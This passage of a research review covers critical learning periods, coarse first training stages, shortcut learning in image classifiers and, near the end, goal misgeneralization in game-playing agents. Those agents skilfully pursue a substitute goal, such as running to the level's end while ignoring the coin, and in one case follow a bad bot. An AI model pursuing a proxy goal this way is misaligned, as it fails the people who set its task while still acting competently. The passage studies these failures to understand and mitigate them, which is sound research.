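Achille and colleagues looked for a cause in the Fisher information, which measures how much a network's predictions change when its weights change slightly. For a network with weights $w$ that gives label $y$ the probability $p_w(y \mid x)$ on picture $x$, they tracked the total

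$$\operatorname{tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w(y \mid x)} \left[\, \lVert \nabla_w \log p_w(y \mid x) \rVert^2 \,\right].$$

In normal training this quantity rises quickly and then falls as accuracy levels off. The harm from a 40-epoch blur follows nearly the same curve. The researchers also computed each layer's share of the quantity. Normally the middle layers have the largest share, but in a network trained on blurred pictures the top layers do, because blurring leaves little fine detail for the middle layers to process. If the blur ends early, the shares shift back. If it ends at epoch 100, they hardly change, and the middle layers stay underdeveloped. The first layer normally includes many filters that respond to fine patterns, but after a long blur all its filters were smooth, and they stayed smooth after training on sharp pictures.

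This would explain why the swaps were harmless. An upside-down cat has the same kinds of edges and fur as an upright one, and renaming the classes requires changes only near the output. Flipping did not change each layer's share of the Fisher information. However, the researchers only observed that Fisher information and sensitivity rise and fall together, and did not test whether changing one affects the other.

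Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, point to competition between sources of information. They cut each CIFAR-10 picture in two and fed the halves into separate branches of one network, which merged further up. In the first stage they blurred only the right half, and afterwards they trained for 180 epochs with both halves sharp. To see which half a unit in the last layer relied on, they held the right half fixed, tried many left halves, and recorded the variance of the unit's output, $V_L$. Doing the reverse gave $V_R$. The score

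$$\frac{V_L - V_R}{V_L + V_R}$$

is 1 for a unit that depends only on the left half, −1 for one that depends only on the right, and 0 for one that depends equally on both. After normal training the scores clustered around 0. After a long enough blur, nearly every unit depended on the left half alone, and this persisted through the 180 sharp epochs. Accuracy fell much less, because half a picture is often enough to recognise the object.

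In a simplified network with two purely linear layers, the inputs share the second layer's weights, so switching off one useful input can delay learning of another. This doesn't happen with a single layer. In Kleinman and colleagues' analysis, the linear network eventually recovers, and they attribute the permanent damage in ordinary networks to nonlinearity. A later paper, *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023), studies the linear case further. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) summarises the mechanism in that paper as a winner-take-all contest, in which one half of the network compensates for defects in the other.

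Kleinman and colleagues also tried a first stage in which the two halves were sharp but came from different pictures, and the correct answer was the class of one or the other at random. This is hard to call a fidelity reduction. The network learned to process each half separately, and most of its units kept doing so after the halves matched again. The network also lost some accuracy. In a harder version, a different type of network had to recognise an action by comparing two frames of a video. A temporary stage with mismatched frames cut its final accuracy by up to 20%. So a swap can also do lasting damage if it removes a relationship that the target task depends on. The damage largely disappeared when the researchers first trained the network to fill in missing patches of the frames, a task in which one frame can help complete the other.

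### Coarse first stages that save computing time

Engineers who train image networks at scale use coarse first stages routinely, and with good results. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *EfficientTrain*, start from the fact that any picture is a sum of waves, from broad gradients (low frequencies) to fine ripples (high frequencies). Their method converts a picture $X$ into a table of wave strengths with the Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$, cuts out the central $B \times B$ block, which holds the lowest frequencies, and converts the block back:

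$$X_c = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\bigl(\mathcal{C}_{B,B}(\mathcal{F}(X))\bigr).$$

The resulting picture has only $B \times B$ pixels. It keeps all the broad structure inside the block and drops the detail outside it. Ordinary shrinking lets in some high-frequency content and gave slightly lower accuracy in the paper's tests.

On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the schedule runs for 300 epochs. $B$ is 160 for the first 180, 192 for the next 60 and the full 224 for the last 60. If computing cost is proportional to the number of pixels, the total comes to

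$$0.6\left(\tfrac{160}{224}\right)^2 + 0.2\left(\tfrac{192}{224}\right)^2 + 0.2 \approx 0.65$$

of the usual cost, in line with the reported speed-up of about 1.5 times. Accuracy held up across convolutional networks and transformers. ResNet-50 went from 78.8% to 79.4%, and DeiT-Small, a small vision transformer, from 80.3% to 80.4%.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) improved the schedule in *EfficientTrain++*, which uses the first 20% of the computing budget at $B = 96$, the next 40% at 160 and the rest at 224. DeiT-Small reached 81.0% with about two thirds of the usual computation. Pre-training a larger network, CSWin-Large, on about 14 million pictures took 79 GPU-days instead of 238, with no loss of accuracy. The networks could also still distinguish fine details. After further training on photographs of dogs, whose breeds differ in small features of the face and coat, DeiT-Small scored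 91.5%, against 90.7% for the version without a coarse stage.

Two features of the method make the coarse stage look better than it is. First, the schedule also starts with mild random distortions of the pictures and strengthens them over time, which raises accuracy by itself. When Wang and colleagues used the cropping alone, accuracy fell by up to 0.3 points. Second, they found the original schedule by searching for the smallest pictures that did not reduce accuracy. Because that search excluded harmful coarse stages, EfficientTrain shows only that a long coarse stage can be harmless.

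### What separates harmful blur from harmless blur

Architecture can't be the main difference, since ResNets appear on both sides. The length of the stage and the amount of detail removed are more likely explanations. Wang and colleagues varied both in an early test with DeiT-Small. They first trained on full-size pictures that kept only the waves inside a circle of radius $r$ in the frequency table, then switched to the originals for the rest of the 300 epochs. Training on the originals throughout gave 80.3% accuracy.

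| Share of the frequency table kept | Filtered for 75 epochs | For 150 | For 225 | For all 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% ($r = 40$) | 80.3% | 80.1% | 79.4% | 78.3% |
| About 23% ($r = 60$) | 80.4% | 80.2% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| About 40% ($r = 80$) | 80.6% | 80.6% | 80.5% | 80.0% |

Longer and stronger filtering does more harm, as in the critical-period experiments, but the losses are tiny. The percentages kept are fairly similar, since shrinking a picture from 32×32 to 8×8 keeps about 6% of its pixels, but the absolute amounts differ greatly. Ten per cent of a 224×224 picture is about 5,000 values per colour channel, enough to recognise a cat easily, while an 8×8 picture has only 64, too few to show more than a smudge.

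In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar threshold in self-supervised training, where the network learns from pictures without labels. They used smaller pictures for the first three quarters of 200 epochs and 224×224 ones for the rest. Starting at 112×112 gave 78.4% accuracy, almost the same as the 78.6% from 250 epochs at full size, and took 14 hours instead of 24. Accuracy was 77.2% when training started at 96×96, but only 70.6% when it started at 64×64.

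The order in which networks learn may explain why mild coarsening does so little harm. Wang and colleagues trained a network on ordinary pictures and tested it during training on two sets of filtered pictures, chosen so that the finished network scored 71.3% on each. After 20 epochs it scored 46.9% on pictures with only low frequencies and 23.9% on pictures with only high ones. A coarse first stage thus removes detail that the network would make little use of that early. It does more harm if it continues past the point where the network would normally start using the detail, or if it also removes the broad structure.

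The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, matters too. In the original experiments it fell by 3% per epoch, including during the blurred stage. A network trained on blurred pictures for 100 epochs therefore began training on sharp ones at about 5% of the control's starting rate. Achille and colleagues checked for this by repeating the experiment with a constant rate, and still found a critical period. But their constant rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the usual starting value, so that network could never make large updates either.

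Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with ResNet-18 and reproduced the damage. He then reset the learning rate to its starting value when training switched to sharp pictures, which almost closed the accuracy gap. Higher restart rates gave better final accuracy. This is evidence against the original claim that no amount of further training can repair the damage. Pawlak also confirmed that more severe blur does more damage when the rate is not reset. At a moderate severity, Gaussian blur lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

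The learning rate can't account for the whole difference, though. On the usual cosine schedule, a network that sees filtered pictures for 225 of 300 epochs has about 15% of its peak rate left at the switch. The critical-period networks had about 16% left after 60 epochs, roughly when the damage became severe. Yet the strongest filter in the table lowered accuracy by less than one point.

Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, dispute that early blur is harmful on balance. They reduced the blur in steps over the first 20% of training and kept mixing in some blurred pictures afterwards. With this curriculum, ResNet-18's error on clean CIFAR-10 pictures rose from 5.2% to 6.9%, but its error on pictures with noise, fog and other corruptions fell from 25.0% to 18.8%. The early timing seems to contribute little to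 that gain. In a separate comparison, blurring a random 20% of pictures throughout training gave 6.2% error on clean pictures and 18.0% on corrupted ones, while the curriculum gave 6.6% and 17.6%. The rise in clean error is hard to interpret because the curriculum's network saw fewer clean pictures than the control.

One result from Raj and colleagues doesn't fit the others here. A network trained for 20 epochs on strongly blurred pictures and then 180 on clean ones, without the mixing, had an error of 20.2% on clean pictures. Achille and colleagues saw no severe damage from so short a blurred stage. Raj and colleagues attribute the result to forgetting, but forgetting how to classify blurred pictures shouldn't make a network worse at clean ones.

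### Lasting effects that accuracy doesn't reveal

These accuracy figures don't measure whether a network has learned a shortcut. A network with three times the error may lack fine-grained filters without following any misleading cue, which is a performance gap. A network that recovers its accuracy after an unusual first stage may also still have been changed by that stage. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the network that started on small pictures matched the control on clean pictures, but did better on pictures with altered contrast (55.2% against 51.5%) and worse on pictures with added noise (29.6% against 32.1%). They conclude that it had come to rely more on fine detail, although one might expect a coarse start to have the opposite effect.

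A swap can leave a trace in the same way. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched abruptly to another, holding the total number of updates fixed. A model switched from German to French finished training able to predict the next piece of French text with 93.6% accuracy, against 93.7% for a model trained only on French. Its ability to recognise German had collapsed within 4,000 updates, but its lowest layers still resembled those of a German model. Models with such a history also relearned their first language 14% faster than models not previously trained on it. This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the lowest layers with those of a model without that history. They suggest that low layers resist change because all the layers above depend on them, which would also explain why blur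 does more lasting harm than flipping. The trace did not make the models worse at French, so it isn't a shortcut.

The harmless swaps in the original experiments were also mild. A picture of a cat keeps the same label when it is turned upside down. Permuting the labels is a more serious change, but every sharp picture in the second stage contradicts the permuted labels, so training corrects the mistake at once. Training corrects a shortcut far less when it gives the right answer on most target examples. For example, in a building where most doors are at the far end of the corridor, the maze-trained robot that heads there is right four times out of five.

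In a variation that produced the closest thing to a shortcut in this literature, Pawlak degraded the early pictures of some classes and left the others clean. The finished network often misclassified pictures from the clean classes as members of the degraded ones. When he degraded half of the classes, the network confused the two groups in both directions, but did not develop such confusions among the always-clean classes. Pawlak warns that resetting the learning rate helps less here, and that high overall accuracy can hide the problem.

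When the first stage degrades only some classes, sharpness helps predict the class. A network can take a shortcut and tell a degraded cat from a clean dog by picture quality alone, without learning how cats and dogs differ, and it will then confuse them once both are sharp. The network might also confuse them because it learned poorer features for the degraded classes. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could degrade test pictures from the clean classes and count how often the network assigns them to the degraded classes, compared with a network that never had the uneven stage. Pawlak reports confusions only on ordinary test pictures.

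## Whether further training removes a misleading cue from an image classifier

In Pawlak's experiment, picture quality may have become a misleading cue. Other researchers plant such a cue deliberately, train the network further and measure how often it still follows the cue. The result depends mostly on what the new pictures contain. Further training usually removes much of the network's reliance on the cue if the cue appears equally often with every answer. If the new pictures lack the cue, the network can learn to classify them well and still follow the cue when it reappears.

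### Why networks prefer the easier cue

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the positions changed it did no better than guessing. It had learned the objects' positions instead of their shapes. A high score on new levels of a practice environment therefore can't rule out a shortcut.

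A small calculation shows why the easier cue tends to win. It borrows its set-up from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), whose researchers brightened every dog picture and darkened every cat picture, and got a network that used brightness alone. Let $y$ be 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. A simple classifier measures brightness $b$ and shape $s$, and gives the right answer the probability

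$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-y(w_b b + w_s s)}}.$$

Both cues always match the label in training, but brightness is the stronger signal, with $b = 4y$ and $s = y$. Each training step changes $w_b$ in proportion to $(1-p)\,y\,b$ and $w_s$ in proportion to $(1-p)\,y\,s$. If both weights start at zero, brightness gains weight four times as fast as shape and supplies 16/17 of the score. As $p$ rises to 0.99, $1-p$ falls from 0.5 to 0.01, so learning nearly stops before shape has much influence.

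The table extends the calculation to two kinds of further training, each run until the classifier is 95% confident about a dog of average brightness ($b=0$). The dark dog is as dark as the training cats.

| Training | $w_b$ | $w_s$ | Probability of "dog" for an average dog | For a dark dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright dogs and dark cats | 1.08 | 0.27 | 57% | 2% |
| Then pictures of average brightness | 1.08 | 2.94 | 95% | 20% |
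| Then equal numbers of bright and dark animals | about 0 | 2.94 | 95% | 95% |

Training on pictures of average brightness never changes the brightness weight $w_b$, because $b$ is zero in all of them. The classifier gets better at using shape, but it still calls a dark dog a cat. Shape would eventually outweigh brightness, but only after almost four times as much further training. In the balanced set, the first dark dogs have $1-p = 0.98$, compared with 0.01 for the bright ones, so $w_b$ falls quickly.

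The 2018 paper named this effect gradient starvation. When the network learns one cue early, little error is left to drive it to learn the others. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect in a network with 500 hidden units. When the training points were shifted slightly so that one axis alone could separate the two classes, the network ignored the other axis.

The preference for simple cues can be extreme. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that stacked handwritten digits on photographs, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks classified every picture correctly by the digit and ignored the photograph, although one of them could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when trained on photographs alone. Simplicity bias can also lower ordinary accuracy. In an artificial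 dataset, one simple cue was right 95% of the time and several more complex cues were always right. Networks relied entirely on the simple cue and scored about 95%, but reached 100% when it was removed.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity (how often it is right) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). In the calculation above, the two cues are equally predictive but brightness is more available. When the difference in availability was large enough, their networks favoured a cue that was right 85% of the time over one that was right 90%. This bias was weak in linear models and grew with the number of layers. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a cue's measured availability rises with its correlation to the label, so the two properties are not fully independent.

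Lowering an image's fidelity changes the availability of its cues, meaning how easily a network can extract them. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match the species. Removing colour or patches from the backgrounds improved accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds. By the same reasoning, a blur that hides the bird's shape but leaves a green or blue background should increase reliance on the background. A coarse first stage could therefore strengthen or weaken a shortcut, depending on which cue it obscures.

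### Balancing the cue or leaving it out

The most encouraging results come from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). In the standard version of Waterbirds, only 240 of 4,795 training pictures show a bird on the wrong background. An ordinary network averaged 98.1% accuracy, but only 74.9% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Kirichenko and colleagues kept all its layers except the last, which turns internal features into an answer, and trained a new last layer on held-out pictures with equal numbers from each combination.

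The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and three other datasets. Group DRO, the comparison method, gives extra weight throughout training to whichever group is doing worst. It needs group labels for the whole training set.

| Dataset and task | Misleading cue | Ordinary training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: land bird or water bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
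| CelebA: blond or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI: how two sentences relate | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments: toxic comment or not | Mention of an identity group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Average accuracy fell, by about four points on each of the two picture datasets, because the cue does help on most examples.

Retraining one layer can work only if the earlier layers already hold the useful features. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which every bird had the matching background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures but 94% on birds against plain grey, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced backgrounds. The network could recognise the birds, but it often classified pictures by the background when the two conflicted. It started from ImageNet weights, though,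 so it may have had many of the features before this training.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, found cues that were much harder to remove. They added a small box to many of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, and the box's position indicated the class. They trained a ResNet-18 on this set, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 2,500 new pictures without boxes. The table shows the results when 60% of the original pictures had a box. In the last column, the box indicates one class and the photograph is chosen at random, so a network that ignores the box should score about 10%.

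| Further training on box-free pictures | Accuracy without a box | With the box in a random place | Answers matching the box on a random photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| All layers, small learning rate | 75.8% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Last layer only | 71.6% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Last layer, then all layers | 70.6% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

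After ordinary fine-tuning, the network classified three quarters of the box-free pictures correctly, but its accuracy fell to less than 24% when the box was moved to a random place. Testing only on box-free pictures would have overstated how well it had learned to recognise the objects.

Lubana and colleagues developed the method in the last row. It builds on mode connectivity, which is whether a path of good solutions joins two sets of network weights. After ordinary fine-tuning at a small or medium learning rate, every blend of the old and new weights still performed well on pictures with boxes, and both networks used the box. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks with no straight path of good blends between them must rely on different cues. Their method therefore pushes the weights away from the old solution until the blends fail. It also makes the network's average internal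 response to each class the same with and without the box. Both steps use the original pictures with boxes as well as the box-free ones, so the method has information that the others lack.

The two papers seem to disagree about last-layer retraining because they used different data for it. Kirichenko and colleagues' held-out pictures included birds on the wrong background, so retraining on them penalised a network for following the background. Lubana and colleagues' fine-tuning pictures had no boxes, so fine-tuning on them did not penalise a network for relying on a box. The second and third rows of the brightness table show the same difference.

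In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) put a yellow square on some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, then adapted the trained network to other datasets. When the new data had no squares, the network stayed sensitive to them, though less so if all the layers were retrained than if only the last one was. When they added squares at random to the new data, retraining all the layers removed the effect, but retraining only the last layer did not fully remove it. In that case the network was also learning a new task, and the square may have affected so many of its frozen features that no new last layer could cancel it out.

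Salman and colleagues found similar effects without planting a cue. ImageNet networks associate a yellow circle with tennis balls and a chain pattern with fences. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has neither class, the networks were still sensitive to these patterns when they were laid over test images. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 were not, so the sensitivity came from the ImageNet stage.

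Later work supports this explanation. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) finds that changing the fine-tuning data can overcome a bias from pretraining, often with no loss of performance. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), Hill, LaBonte and colleagues investigated earlier reports that retraining the last layer helps even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data. They found no improvement when the held-out data had the same group balance as the training data, and large gains when the balance was better. Two methods that had seemed to work without balanced data turned out to balance the groups implicitly. The experiments didn't support the team's initial hypothesis that the reported gains were a side effect of how networks compress their features late in training.

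The learning rate also matters, as it did in Pawlak's experiments with blur. Lubana and colleagues found that a large rate made networks ignore the box, but with only 2,500 pictures it left them poor at recognising objects, much as if they had started from scratch. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also links high rates to less reliance on misleading cues.

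### When the useful features are missing

A new last layer can't help if the earlier layers never learned the useful features. Kirichenko and colleagues looked for such cases using stacked pictures like Shah and colleagues' digits and photographs. When the digit was always right, networks scored 0% on the worst group, but a new last layer could often still recover the other half of the picture if it showed another digit or an item of clothing. Recovery was harder when a perfectly predictive digit was paired with a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit was wrong in 1% of training pictures, a new last layer could recover the photograph's class almost as well as a network trained on photographs alone. This suggests that a few counterexamples in a simplified stage may be enough for a network to learn the useful features, even if it still relies on the shortcut.

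*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of a network whose real task requires combining two inputs, while a third, simpler input also predicts the answer. The simpler feature competes with the real one and eventually suppresses it, and it always dominates when it is perfectly correlated with the answer.

A misleading cue can be easier to remove by fine-tuning if it appears in every training picture than if it appears in only some. When every picture had the box, Lubana and colleagues' networks learned nothing about the objects, so they had to learn a new way of classifying them even when fine-tuned on box-free pictures at a small learning rate. A network that has already learned some useful features can adapt to clean pictures by adjusting those features, and still respond to the box. There were signs of this at lower proportions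 too. After fine-tuning at the medium rate, accuracy on pictures with a randomly placed box rose from 23.6% to 49.6% as the share of training pictures with boxes rose from 60% to 90%.

*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) finds that earlier layers often hold more useful features for unfamiliar conditions than the layer just before the output. Classifiers built on those earlier layers without data from the new conditions often performed nearly as well as last-layer retraining with such data.

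### Starting with the easy examples

A curriculum that puts easy examples first could make a shortcut worse, because the easy examples are often the ones on which the shortcut works. *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) found that networks of the same type learn pictures in a fairly consistent order even when nobody imposes one. Ranking the Waterbirds pictures by that order would probably put most birds with the wrong background last, making the background a nearly perfect cue in the first stage. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, reducing the share of birds on the wrong background from 5% to zero cut worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 38.4%, but those networks were never given the missing examples, which a curriculum would add later.

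Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, tested what happens when the counterexamples return, and found that easy-first order can weaken a shortcut. Their task was to sort eight cartoon insects, each described by three features with two possible values, into good and bad. One feature gave the right answer for six insects and the wrong answer for the other two. Each learner saw 240 examples in five blocks:

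- Under the easy-first order, the two exceptions made up none of the first block and half of the last.
- Under the mixed order, they made up a quarter of every block.
- Under the reverse order, they were common at first and absent at the end.

All learners saw each insect equally often overall. Small networks trained easy-first relied heavily on the single feature at first, and their accuracy on exceptions dropped to about 22%, well below chance. By the end, they were 6.3 percentage points more accurate on exceptions than the mixed-order networks. The easy-first networks had just seen many exceptions, so Rubruck and colleagues repeated the experiment with an extra block of the usual mixture for every network. An advantage of 4.0 points remained, while the harm from the reverse order disappeared. People showed a similar pattern. After easy-first training, 65% followed both the rule and its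 exceptions, compared with 44% after mixed training and 19% after the reverse order.

Rubruck and colleagues propose that learners first discard the features that the simple rule doesn't need, and that a growing share of exceptions forces them to recover those features. When the networks were trained in the easy-first order, their internal responses to the two exceptions moved further apart.

Their second experiment comes closer to an environment swap. The networks first practised on a different task, which needed either one feature or a combination of two, and then learned to sort the original insects. With the mixed order, networks that had practised the one-feature task reached 70.8% on exceptions near the end of training, against 73.8% for the others. The overly simple practice task therefore left a small bias towards simple rules compared with the harder one. Every network practised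 first, so the experiment doesn't show whether the simple task was worse than no practice. The easy-first order also helped more after one-feature practice, adding 5.1 points on exceptions, compared with 1.8 after two-feature practice.

These were tiny networks with three inputs, and nobody has shown that the benefit extends to photographs. Earlier work on training with easy examples first doesn't answer the question either. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) combines each relevant picture with a distractor, but the distractors are irrelevant to the answer, so a network gains nothing by relying on them.

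### Learners that collect their own data

The classifier results suggest that, for the delivery robot, it matters whether training in the real building would contradict a habit from the practice stage or never test it. A coarse simulator shares its goal and most of its objects with the building, so training there tends to expose the simulator's flaws, as when the corner-cutting robot scrapes a wall. A substitute environment is more likely to contain cues that the building lacks. If every exit in the maze is green and nothing in the building is, further training may not change the robot's attraction to green until someone hangs a green poster in the corridor. Swapping the environment could therefore leave more persistent shortcuts than lowering its fidelity, although the classifier experiments didn't compare the two directly.

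Designers also have an advantage over people who collect photographs. If they anticipate the cue, they can balance it from the start by moving the exit at random or changing its colour from run to run.

The comparison fails because classifiers and robots get their training data differently. A classifier is shown the dark dog regardless of its earlier answers, and the label gives the right answer. A robot's policy determines which situations the robot meets, and the reward only scores what it did. If the robot drives past a door halfway along the corridor and finds nothing at the far end, the missing reward counts against the whole run without showing that it should have stopped at the door. A strong habit of heading for the far end also keeps the robot from trying the door, just as undervalued routes go untried in Cutler and colleagues' analysis.

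## Game-playing agents that learn the wrong goal in simplified levels

Researchers have trained agents on video game levels where the prize always stands in the same place, then moved the prize to see where the agent goes. The agent often still heads skilfully for the old place. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one that earned reward in training. Falling into a pit or getting stuck is a different failure, in which the agent loses its abilities. Goal misgeneralization is a kind of shortcut, and it can do more damage than incompetence because the agent still acts effectively.

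### CoinRun and the mazes

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and earns 10 points, the only reward in the game. CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a collection of games with randomly generated levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few levels. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end.

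The team found similar failures in three maze games:

| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a line | A yellow line is the prize | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

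In Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Collecting every key is a good plan when chests are plentiful, but when keys are plentiful, half of them are useless and fetching those wastes time.

Counting collected coins overstates how well an agent has learned to seek them, because an agent running to the right hits many coins on the way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.1% of them, but a program that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.5%. To account for accidental collection, Langosco and colleagues recorded how often an agent reached the end without the coin, and compared this with the rate for an agent that could not see the coin. Their agents missed the coin less often than this baseline,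 so they may not have ignored it completely.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made agents miss the coin far less often, and larger shares reduced misses further. Agents in the maze needed more variety in training. They still used the cheese's usual location as a guide when it could appear anywhere in a small region around the corner, and stopped only when the region was quite large.

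Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind replicated the CoinRun result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), using a different training algorithm and a network with memory. When they moved the coin, their agents scored almost the same whether it was visible or invisible, which is good evidence that the agents collected it by accident. The team then spread the training coins evenly over part of each level, and found that covering the rightmost fifth was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. An agent that runs for the wall will sometimes jump over such a coin, so an agent that seeks the coin earns more reward.

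The DeepMind team also found that agents learned wrong goals after two other simplifications that curriculum designers often use. One was shortening the episodes. In a small grid game, agents earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught them, and could pick up shields that destroyed monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them during training. When these agents played 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting useless shields and took fewer apples than agents trained on long episodes. Training on 100-step episodes prevented this.

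The other simplification was an expert bot. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order, and during training the bot often showed it the correct one. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a bad order, the agent followed it and did far worse than it would have by moving at random, even though it could observe its own negative rewards. The task's designers hadn't intended it to produce a wrong goal.

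### Levels that never separate two goals

The training levels use the standard version of CoinRun, with the coin at the right-hand end; moving the coin is the researchers' modification. Fixing the coin's position changes only the starting conditions. It doesn't blur the levels or give them false rules, so it is neither a fidelity reduction nor an environment swap. The levels are a narrow sample of the target task, and within that sample "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earn the same reward.

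The theoretical guarantees don't detect this problem. The simulation lemma would assign these levels an error of zero, since every action has the same results and rewards as in the target. But the agent never trains in a state where the coin is elsewhere, so its behaviour there depends on how its network happens to generalise. Putting the cheese in the corner also meets Li and colleagues' condition for a safe edit if the agent can see the whole maze, because knowing that a designer put it there doesn't change the rewards to expect. The right policy is still among the best in the edited maze, but a policy that always heads for the corner is equally good there.

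Langosco and colleagues expect agents to prefer a substitute goal when it is easier for the network to learn or gives more frequent feedback, much as classifiers prefer brightness to shape. Moving right is a simple rule that applies at every step, and agents pick up keys more often than they open chests.

Both coarse copies and substitute environments can have this flaw. The stand-in maze has it because the exit is always at the far end. A coarse simulation of the office building would have it too if every practice run ended at the same door. Coarsening can also create the flaw in levels where the goal's position varies. The coin covers only a few pixels, and if blurring erased it, running right would probably be close to the best available policy, even with coins placed at random. Varying the goal's position and keeping it visible therefore matter at least as much as which kind of simplification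 the designer chooses.

### Whether the agent represents the coin at all

Later work suggests that a CoinRun agent may not detect the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let an agent trained on ordinary levels request actions from a second agent, which was trained on levels where the coin had been moved. In one test, the first agent requested help whenever it was uncertain which action to take. It did so mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely as it passed the coin.

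Trinh and colleagues then trained two controllers on levels with moved coins to decide when to request help. One took the screen as input and requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other took only the activity of the agent's second-to-last layer as input and requested help 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It tended to request help near ledges, whether or not there was a coin.

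The researchers infer that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin, which is plausible but not conclusive. Both controllers collected the coin more reliably than any other method, so the second may have gained little from information about the coin even if it was available. Earlier layers might also hold information that the second-to-last layer has discarded. Other evidence from Langosco and colleagues supports the inference. Their agents' critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave nearly the same estimates when they added or removed the coin.

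The critic and the policy had different wrong goals. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions just in front of the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. The "goal" in goal misgeneralization is therefore a description of behaviour, and the network need not store a goal. If the network has no feature for the coin, further training has to build one, which may take longer than giving more weight to an existing feature.

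### Choosing levels by regret

A designer who knows which cue is misleading can vary it, as the coin experiments did. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a method that doesn't need this knowledge. It trains the agent mostly on levels where its regret is high. Regret is the gap between the best possible return on a level $\theta$ and the return of the current policy $\pi$:

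$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Suppose the best policy earns 0.9 in every maze, and the cheese is away from the corner in one maze in a hundred. A policy that always goes to the corner earns 0.9 in ninety-nine mazes and 0 in the other, so its average regret, or shortfall from the best policy, is only 0.009. Ordinary training may stop before it corrects such a small shortfall. But in the maze where the cheese is elsewhere, the regret is 0.9, so a method that looks for the worst case will keep picking that maze until the agent learns to go to the cheese.

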